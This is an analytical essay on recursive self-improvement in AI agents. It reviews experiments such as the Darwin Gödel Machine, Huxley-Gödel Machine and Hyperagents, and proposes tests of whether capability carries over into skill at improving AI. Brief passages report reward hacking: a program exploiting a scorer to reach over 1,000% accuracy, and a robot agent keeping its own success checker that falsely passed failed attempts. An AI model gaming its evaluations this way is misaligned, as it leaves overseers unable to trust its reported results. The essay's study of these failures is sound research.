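Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an *improver*. This is a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. An improver is also a piece of code, so they gave it its own text to improve. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the scoring rule, then

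Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

An improver's score was the quality of the solutions it produced for a separate programming task. In the main experiment, this task was to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabelled. Only the improver changed between rounds.

With GPT-4, the average score on new examples of the task rose over one to three rounds. It fell with GPT-3.5, and only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. The score fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open model, partly because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

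The original improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, so someone who picked the model with the higher starting score would have picked GPT-3.5, which got worse. Zelikman and colleagues think GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it more often wrote complicated solutions that ran out of time. GPT-4 was the more capable model in general, so the result is compatible with general capability helping self-improvement. But the score on a single task can be a bad guide to which model will improve itself.

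GPT-3.5 also proposed some methods, such as randomly replacing bits of text, that did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code. A method could therefore seem fine on the test task but ruin the next round. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that is better at other tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself".

They also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, after four rounds, and tested it on five new tasks. It beat the original on all five. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. So the program had become better at improving other code, but none of the five tasks was to improve its own.

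### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The first agent is a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The search keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each iteration, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new versions. A fixed procedure turns the records of that agent's failures into a proposal for a new feature, and the agent writes the feature into its own code. The search then tests the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive.

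The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix problems in real software. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model, the proposal procedure and the selection rule stayed the same throughout. Each iteration adds one agent to a branching tree, so there were fewer than 80 rounds between the first agent and the best one.

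The design relies on a narrow form of the carry-over assumption. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher coding score indicates better coding, and that a system that codes better is also better at modifying itself. Editing its own code is a coding task, so this is about as favourable a case for carry-over as possible.

The researchers compared the full self-editing system with a version in which the original agent did all the editing. That version improved in the early iterations and then levelled off, while the self-editing system kept improving. This is decent evidence that some of the gains carried over, because the later agents seem to have been more useful editors than the original.

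The highest-scoring agents weren't necessarily the best at improving themselves. On the SWE-bench run, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded both.

### Scores and descendants in the Huxley-Gödel Machine

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's benchmark score predicts its potential to lead to better agents later, which they call *metaproductivity*. They found that the score was an unreliable predictor and named this problem the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

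Their measure borrows the biological term *clade*, which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the score we should expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the search estimates it by pooling results:

estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose two agents have each taken 60 tests and have two descendants that have done the same:

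| | Own result | Descendants | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 24 and 24 of 60 | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 30 and 33 of 60 | 87 of 180 (48%) |

A search that goes by an agent's own score would edit A next. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to edit B, whose descendants are improving. For each clade, it randomly draws a pass rate that is plausible given the results so far, then edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agent can still be chosen.

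The search decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade-metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that every edit uses the same amount, and that only the final agent matters. This is a good reason to aim for clade-metaproductivity, but it doesn't show how accurate the pooled estimate is.

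To measure the mismatch, they ran three search methods. For each agent in the finished trees, they found the best score among its descendants and checked how well the measure the method used to choose which agents to edit had predicted that score. One method, SICA from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), always edits the highest-scoring agent so far. The weighted correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results.

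| Search method | Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | clade's pooled score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score accounts for roughly 8% to 20% of the variation in how good its best descendant was, based on the squares of these correlations. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade figure.

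### How large the mismatch really is

The size of the mismatch is hard to estimate because some features of the experiment make it look larger than it is and others make it look smaller.

Noise in the scores weakens any measured correlation. An agent that would solve 45% of tasks in the long run will often score six percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60 tasks. The first agent scored 40% and the best ones between 50% and 57%, so chance differences were about as large as many real ones. If half the variation in agents' own scores was noise, a true correlation of 0.63 would be measured as 0.44.

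Inheritance has the opposite effect. A descendant starts with its ancestor's code, so a high scorer will tend to have high-scoring descendants even if it edits no better than other agents. If one agent scores 50% and its best descendant scores 52%, while another scores 40% and its best descendant scores 50%, the first has the higher metaproductivity, but the second led to five times as much improvement. The correlations in the table use the scores that descendants reach, rather than the gains that would reflect improving ability. An agent's own score might therefore predict improving ability even less well than it predicts metaproductivity.

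The comparison with the clade measure also isn't quite like for like. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use an agent's own score as the guide, but their correlations differ because each was calculated on the tree its own search produced. The clade figures come from a third tree. They also depend on hindsight, because they pool the results of an agent's descendants, and a new agent has none, so its clade measure is just its own score.

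The results are also harder to interpret because different models made the edits and took the tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and GPT-5 mini solved the benchmark tasks. A harness that helps a small model fix bugs may not help a larger model redesign a harness. This could create some mismatch between benchmark scores and the ability to self-improve that wouldn't exist if one model did both.

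Wang and colleagues then compared the best agents that each method found with 800 tests:

| | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest on both benchmarks, and it used 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, 34 against 32, and that difference could easily be luck. SICA ran into repeated errors less than halfway through its SWE-bench budget. The new search also tests agents one task at a time and runs many steps in parallel, so the higher scores can't be credited to the clade measure alone, and the time saved even less so.

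The same table suggests that relying on plain scores still gives most of the gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine achieved 80% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench and two thirds of it on Polyglot. In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also beat its ancestor by 40.1% to 34.8% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark. That is good evidence that it was better at coding, but again it doesn't show whether it was better at editing itself.

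Despite the mismatch, the correlations between coding skill and self-improvement are all positive, and even a modest one is useful to a search that can try dozens of agents. But it isn't safe to assume that a 10% better coder is a 10% better self-improver, even in the domain where the two skills should be closest.

Later systems have mostly refined the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that progress so far has come from better archives and better ways of choosing which agent to edit or test. It adds comparisons between agents that attempted the same task, to find which inherited habits caused their results to differ.

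### Hyperagents and improvement outside coding

Coding is a special case because the test and the self-editing use the same skill. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of poetry to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption is unlikely to hold outside coding. If the test were writing poetry, an agent could become a better poet without becoming any better at changing its own code.

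They therefore make the improvement procedure editable too. A *hyperagent* is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model stays fixed. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing which hyperagent to edit also stay fixed.

On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The larger differences came from two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. After 100 iterations, the median results on unseen tests were:

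| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review look worse than they are. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so anything that fixed the format would have raised the score a lot. One hyperagent accepted 94% of the papers in training and still got 52% of them right. Comparing the last two rows is more informative for robot rewards, where the first agent occasionally produced something that worked.

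The most relevant experiment tested whether a meta agent that has learned to improve one kind of agent can improve another. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and measured the gain on unseen tests. This measures the ability to improve agents almost directly, because the model and the number of attempts are the same in every case.

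| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Gains on the new task depended almost entirely on skill at improving agents, and little on skill at the old tasks. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine made no gains on the new task, although their task agents had done well on the old ones. Other systems with similar scores on the old tasks were much better at improving an agent in a new domain.

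The hyperagents had learned fairly ordinary methods. They kept records of which changes had helped and wrote notes for later versions about what to try next. These methods would help with almost any task, which probably explains why they transferred. Part of the gain must again have come from getting the answer format right, because every agent started with a score at or near zero on the maths task.

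It's less clear whether such gains build on each other. When the transferred hyperagents could also keep editing their meta agents, they reached 0.640 after 200 iterations. Hyperagents with no earlier experience started far behind but reached 0.610, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The task may have had little room left for improvement, since a grader built by people scored 0.670 on the same test. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

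This counts partly against the carry-over assumption, because systems that got better at their tasks didn't also get better at making improvements. But a system that worked on its improvement procedure did get better at making them, and the skill was useful in a domain it had never seen. A developer who noticed carry-over failing could therefore try to train the missing ability directly.

### Producing changes and checking them

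All these systems rely mainly on a benchmark to tell good changes from bad ones. A system that had to judge its own changes would need to be good at judging them as well as making them.

A simple calculation shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose that a share p of proposed changes help, that the rest do equal harm, and that the judge accepts helpful changes with probability t and harmful ones with probability f. The system improves on average only if

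p × t > (1 − p) × f

If one change in five helps, the judge must be more than four times as likely to accept a helpful change as a harmful one for most accepted changes to help. If only one in twenty helps, it must be more than nineteen times as likely. Good changes probably become rarer as a system improves, so it may have to get better at checking changes just to keep improving. A round that improves only its ability to produce ideas won't make it better at checking them.

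Checking a solution can also be easier than producing one, and then many attempts can make up for a low success rate, as in the search for a faster program. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a version of this method on its own, in which it makes several attempts at a task and a language model chooses the best.

Language models are less reliable without outside feedback. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the evidence. Models that criticize and revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few attempts. In one set of experiments, models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning and often made their answers worse. In another, models failed to fix errors even when shown where they were. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations received the right objections but didn't act on the important ones.

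An outside test doesn't completely solve the problem, because a system can exploit mistakes in it. In an early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape and was scored at over 1,000% accuracy. One response is to improve the checker along with the system it checks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent and uses the reviews as an extra signal before the full test. The final evaluation is still a coding benchmark, and nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction.

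### Whether self-improvement requires self-reference

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang go further and argue that self-improvement needs an ability that ordinary tests don't measure. They start from John von Neumann's view that machines below some level of complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. He concluded that a machine able to reproduce itself needs both a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism.

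A program can contain such a description. A *quine*, for example, is a program that prints its own text. More generally, Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that for any procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and modifies what it finds. They call this ability *introspection* and propose that it is necessary for fully autonomous self-improvement. In their view, current language models have it only partially, because they can't inspect most of what produces their answers.

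If they are right, a system could be excellent at research on other systems and still stall when it tried to improve itself. But the argument concerns a system that can modify every part of itself without help, and most recursive self-improvement wouldn't need to work that way. An AI that trains a new model from scratch has to understand training, and people have learned to train models without a complete description of their own brains. The agents in these experiments can also open their own harness as a file, edit it and run a test without first simulating themselves.

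The theorem shows that self-reference is possible for programs in general, but it doesn't show that today's models lack what they need, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an assessment of current designs. Being able to predict the effects of changing itself would still be valuable to a system because it would need fewer tests. This matters much more when a test means training a large model than when it means running a few coding problems.

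### Rounds that retrain the model

A fixed language model limits how far any of these loops can go, since a harness can only make better use of abilities the model already has. But gains from improving a harness can carry over to a different model. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched that agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original harness with the same new model.

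A few experiments from late 2026 also change the model's weights. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first rewrote its harness, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its own model on them, and the score rose to 88%. Here an improved system did carry out the next improvement, but the experiment covers only two steps and doesn't show whether the original agent could have written equally good examples.

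*RSI-Env* also reports that stronger outside improvers didn't consistently produce better results, and that gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere. The finding about stronger improvers gives some reason to doubt the second link in the chain, from research ability to improving ability. The losses matter for the fourth link, because a later round may need whatever the system lost.

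*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a longer run. A coding agent used six labelled aerial images and 4,194 unlabelled ones to train a model that marks the type of land in each part of an image. In each generation, the best system so far labelled the unlabelled images, and a new model learned from those labels. The score, which measures how well the predicted areas overlap with the true ones, rose in all eight generations, from 56.7 to 61.9. The agent eventually wrote scripts that ran the loop without it.

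Here improvement carried over for eight generations in a row, because an image model that labels land better also provides better labels for its successor. But the image model, like AlphaGo Zero, didn't design the procedure that improved it. A language model did the research, and that model stayed the same.

Longer runs need protection against lucky results. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) retrains groups of language-model agents on what they produce together, and tests each new generation on tasks that no earlier round has used. In one setting, the new generation replaces the old one only if its gain exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A generation that is no better would pass about 5% of the time, so ten such rounds would have about a 40% chance of at least one false success. Reusing the same tasks would make this worse, because the search could gradually favor generations that happen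 to do well on those tasks.

Scores can also rise because a system gets extra attempts. *RSI-Opt* (2026) evolves instructions and tools for an agent that designs training methods, while keeping the language model and the procedure for proposing changes fixed. It acknowledges that isolating the benefit of inheritance would require a separate comparison with independent proposals given the same budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets stricter conditions for its own experiments, including repeated gains within one run, a fixed budget for testing every agent, and success on tasks not used for selection. Meeting those conditions can show that the agents keep getting better at AI research tasks. Testing whether they also get better at producing successors would require giving an early agent and a late one the same starting system and budget, then comparing what they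 build.

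## What evidence would test the assumption

The prediction that AI systems will keep getting better can't test the carry-over assumption, because people on both sides of the argument expect it. They disagree about what would happen over several rounds with compute, time and human help held fixed:

| View | General capability | Research ability | Improving ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability carries over | Rises every round | Rises in step with general capability | Rises in step with research ability |
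| Several abilities rise together | Rises, though different tests lead in different rounds | Rises unevenly, and weak areas catch up | Rises over several rounds, with pauses |
| A scarce ability is left behind | Rises, mostly on tests with checkable answers | Rises on checkable tasks and stalls on open-ended ones | Rises at first, then stops |

A fair comparison of how well builders improve AI gives each of them the same starting point. Comparing the size of each round's gain isn't enough, because gains could shrink on any of these views as the easy improvements run out.

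To test whether AI research relies on one ability or on several that improve together, a developer could train a system only on coding and see whether it also gets better at choosing experiments.

The scarce-ability view risks becoming impossible to refute. If AI systems were still getting better at improving themselves after ten rounds, a defender could say that the shortage will appear in the eleventh. Anyone who holds this view should name the scarce ability in advance and say roughly when it will start to matter.

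### An experiment over several rounds

A direct test could run like this:

1. Choose a first system, S₀, and fix the budget for one round: chips, days, tools and hours of human help.
2. Prepare a broad set of tests and a set of research tasks, and keep both away from every system. Some research tasks should have automatic scores, and experts should judge the others.
3. Let S₀ build S₁. Then let S₁ build S₂, starting from its own weights and code, and continue for at least five rounds on the same budget.
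4. As a control, let S₀ build every later generation as well. When S₃ builds S₄, give S₀ a copy of S₃ and the same budget, and let it build a rival S₄.
5. Repeat every build several times.
6. Score each generation on the broad tests, on the research tasks and on the successors it produced.

If S₃ produces an excellent successor, it may be good at building or just a good system to build on. The control distinguishes these by having S₀ improve a copy of S₃. If S₀ does equally well, then S₃ is no better a builder than S₀. The control also measures diminishing returns, because S₀ never changes. If its gains shrink from one generation to the next, improvements must be getting harder to find.

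*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) offers a protocol that would need little change to score successors. An agent gets four hours on one chip to rewrite the training algorithm in a research project. It submits only the code, which then trains a model from scratch within a fixed budget, so the agent can't gain by submitting a model that it trained with extra compute. An evaluator that the agent can't access scores the result.

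*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, proposes a stricter test, which checks whether what a system learned from earlier improvements helps it revise itself. One copy of the improved system revises itself with that knowledge and another without it. The first revision must beat both the second and the system they started from, so a revision that changes nothing can't pass. None of the robot studies in the review had isolated such a gain. The test is easiest when the knowledge is in notes or code that a researcher can remove. Knowledge stored in a model's weights would need a different design.

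### A worked example with invented numbers

Let q be a system's research ability, with S₀ at 1. A builder's gain is the percentage by which its successor's q exceeds that of the starting system. For each generation n, divide the gain it achieves by the gain S₀ achieves from the same starting point, and call the ratio m. This is improving ability relative to S₀. The amount by which improving ability rises per unit of research ability, both in proportional terms, is then

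e = log(mₙ / mₙ₋₁) / log(qₙ / qₙ₋₁)

If e is 1, improving ability rises in proportion to research ability. If e is 0, better researchers are no better at building successors. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| System | Broad test score | q | Gain when it builds | Gain when S₀ builds from it | m | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 50 | 1.00 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | – |
| S₁ | 56 | 1.20 | 21.0% | 17.5% | 1.20 | 1.0 |
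| S₂ | 62 | 1.45 | 19.8% | 15.0% | 1.32 | 0.5 |
| S₃ | 68 | 1.74 | 16.5% | 12.5% | 1.32 | 0.0 |

From S₁ to S₂, for example, improving ability rises by 10% and research ability by 21%, so e = log 1.10 / log 1.21 = 0.5.

The broad score and research ability both rise every round, the broad score by six points each time. But S₀'s own gains fall from 20% to 12.5%, which shows that improvements get much harder to find from the start. Without the control, someone would see only gains of 20%, 21%, 19.8% and 16.5%, and might conclude that improvements were getting slightly harder to find. Building ability improved for two rounds, which hid the growing difficulty, and then stopped improving.

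The ratios are meaningful only if q has real units. Burtsev suggests measuring research ability by what it costs to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. A system with a q of 1.2 would then do the same research as S₀ for 1/1.2 of the cost. This works well for tasks S₀ can already do, but a task S₀ can't do at any price has no starting cost. Those tasks may be the most interesting, so researchers should report them separately.

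### Why one round can't settle the matter

S₀ does all the building in the first round, so we can't estimate e until S₁ builds something and we can compare the two. In the example, the first estimate is 1.0, which looks like perfect carry-over, but two generations later the estimate is zero.

First rounds can also be unusually productive. *The Trinity* (2026) reports four rounds of improvement in a system of agents that handle images as well as text. Its average score on benchmarks it hadn't trained on rose from 42.1 to 64.1, but the last three rounds contributed only 6.4 of those 22 points. If every round had matched the first, the score would have passed 100, the maximum. The underlying model stayed fixed, so most of the possible gain from improving the harness may have come in the first round.

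A self-amplifying loop can mislead too, and Burtsev's reproduction number shows why it may at first be too slow to notice:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. If R is 1.1 and an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research, its effect can grow by at most 10% per cycle, or 21% a year, even with unlimited research effort. Detecting that growth in noisy data would take several cycles.

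### The closest existing test

The research company Weco AI has run a small version of this experiment. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a builder agent that rewrites the harness of a research agent and keeps each rewrite that scores higher on hidden data. Over eight days, seven successful rewrites raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

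That human-made agent also did all the building, so the eight-day run resembles the control arm, and none of its seven improvements came from a better builder.

Weco then ran what it calls an *ignition test*. It used the best research agent from the first 50 steps as the builder in three new runs, and the human-made agent as the builder in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the new builder and 0.782 with the human-made one. The new builder reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-made one after about 40, but the team calls the result inconclusive because each builder had three runs.

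The tie is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached, so the grade may have had little room left to rise, and builders of different ability would then get similar grades. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same problem with their measure of hyperagents' gains. Weco also didn't test the simple agent that the lineage began with. If that agent was a poor builder, matching the human-made one would be a big improvement, so the test can't show how much improving ability rose.

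### What could make the results misleading

Test questions, or close copies of them, may leak into a successor's training data, and the risk is higher for later generations. The safest remedy is to write new tasks after the last round and score every generation on them together. Unpublished research questions, like those in the shadow evaluations, would work well.

When a laboratory keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate successors, it selects partly for luck. If twenty candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of three points, the winner's score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The laboratory should therefore choose successors with one set of tasks and report results from another.

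Even when agents are selected on honest scores, they can fail to keep improving at the intended skill. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrote themselves to prove more theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When the training tasks never changed, the agents mastered some of them and then mostly tried small variations. When the tasks got harder, the best agent solved 45.1% of unseen problems by generation 15, more than either of the top agents from the fixed set, though progress on those problems was still uneven. A test of the assumption should therefore make the training tasks harder over time but compare all generations on the same set of tasks.

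The systems also mustn't control how their success is judged. Luo and colleagues report a simulated robot run in which an agent saved its own program for recognizing success. The program marked 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

Later rounds may use more compute than earlier ones, so comparing builders over the same number of rounds can be misleading. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving old and new builders the same starting information and plotting their gains on unseen tests against the compute and test attempts they used. The compute total should include running the successor, since a system that thinks ten times as long may score higher without being a better design.

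Compute doesn't guarantee a good successor. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a model, and the chip-hours they used correlated at −0.21 with people's ratings of the models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. This compares different agents, so it doesn't show what any one of them would have done with a larger budget. But it does suggest that agents differ a lot in how well they use compute, which is what the experiment needs to measure.

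An hourly log can understate human help. A researcher who points out one bad assumption may save a project, but the log would show only two minutes of work. Luo and colleagues suggest recording separately when a person takes control, corrects an action, checks a result or approves a change. People may take control less often but check more, and a single total can hide that change. They also describe a robot-learning method that doesn't credit the robot's earlier actions with a success if a person stepped in to rescue the attempt. A self-improvement experiment could treat the AI's earlier work the same way when a person rescues a project.

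Noise and the small number of generations make carry-over hard to measure. Suppose each gain in the invented example has a standard error of two percentage points. The first estimate of e is then 1.0 plus or minus 1.6, a range that includes no carry-over. Reducing the standard error of e to 0.2 would take about 17 times as many builds. Running several separate lineages would be better than adding rounds to one, because a lucky or unlucky early successor affects every later generation in its lineage. Weco says a decisive ignition test would already be prohibitively expensive, so the first good results will probably come from small models, and someone will then have to check whether they hold for large ones.

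### Measuring the feedback without a full experiment

Some researchers think that growth models and historical data have little more to offer on the software intelligence explosion, and they have proposed experiments instead. These include giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much software progress each makes, testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and separating the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. The experiments would mostly measure compute shortages and diminishing returns. They could also test carry-over if the teams were randomly assigned different generations of AI. Even then, a large productivity gain would show that an AI is good at research, but not necessarily that it is good at improving AI.

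Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the whole loop from data that laboratories already have. They multiply the strengths of its steps. Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With no growth in compute or staff, progress keeps accelerating if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

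They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The middle term must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

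Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies showed no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point:

log(4) / 16 = 0.087

The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold for the product to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

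The paper describes the calculation as very rough, and the estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the true productivity gain was twofold, the product falls to 0.28. But one of the studies the paper cites puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, and using that figure with the others unchanged raises the product to about 1.18. A current estimate might also differ from an average over more than a year. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

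The middle term is the main difficulty in testing carry-over. Cunningham and colleagues say it is the hardest to measure, and they have to infer it from staff's reports of their own productivity. They also use a general index, although they point out that the loop needs only *narrow* capabilities, those that help improve algorithms. *Broad* capabilities, which matter to the wider economy, don't appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. The index could therefore hardly move while a laboratory had a strong loop in optimizing code, or it could rise because of abilities that the loop doesn't use. An estimate based on unseen research tasks would test carry-over more directly.

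### Records that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like to see:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, with the training compute of models released since 2024
- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances comes from AI

They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers answer 1.2 times as fast for twice the researchers and 1.3 times as fast for twice the compute, the separate effects multiply to 1.56, so an answer of 2 for doubling both would suggest that researchers and compute are complements. Managers' guesses could be badly wrong, but there is hardly any other evidence at present.

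None of this would show whether a new model is better than an old one at building models. To find out, laboratories could keep old models available and, at each release, give the new model and its predecessors the same frozen research project and budget, then compare the models that each one trains. Anthropic's test of how much each model can speed up training code already does something similar for one narrow problem. The results should include failed attempts, human help by type, and whatever got worse. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that a system may have exchanged one ability for another. A laboratory worried about trade secrets could publish only the ratio of the new model's gain to the old one's.

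### Results that should change minds

Someone who expects intelligence to carry over should become less confident if research ability rises by half or more over five rounds but the newest system is no better than S₀ at building from the same starting point. The estimate would have to be precise enough to rule out an e of about 0.5, because partial carry-over can still produce a lot of growth. The weak link between an agent's benchmark score and its descendants' performance in the Huxley-Gödel experiments is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish it.

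Sceptics often predict that friction will slow self-improvement. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models will become central to their own development but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, with more waste and repetition as laboratories add compute and agents. Sceptics who hold this view should reconsider if e stays near 1 for five or more rounds on a fixed budget, particularly if experts judge some of the research and human help doesn't increase.

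Carry-over doesn't by itself imply an explosion. If e had been 1 throughout the invented example, the gains would have been 20%, 21%, 21.8% and 22.1%, because better building would have only slightly outpaced the growing difficulty of the problems. If e fell to zero, a laboratory could train the scarce ability and run the comparison again. If the ability to improve AI then rose, both believers and sceptics would have been partly right.
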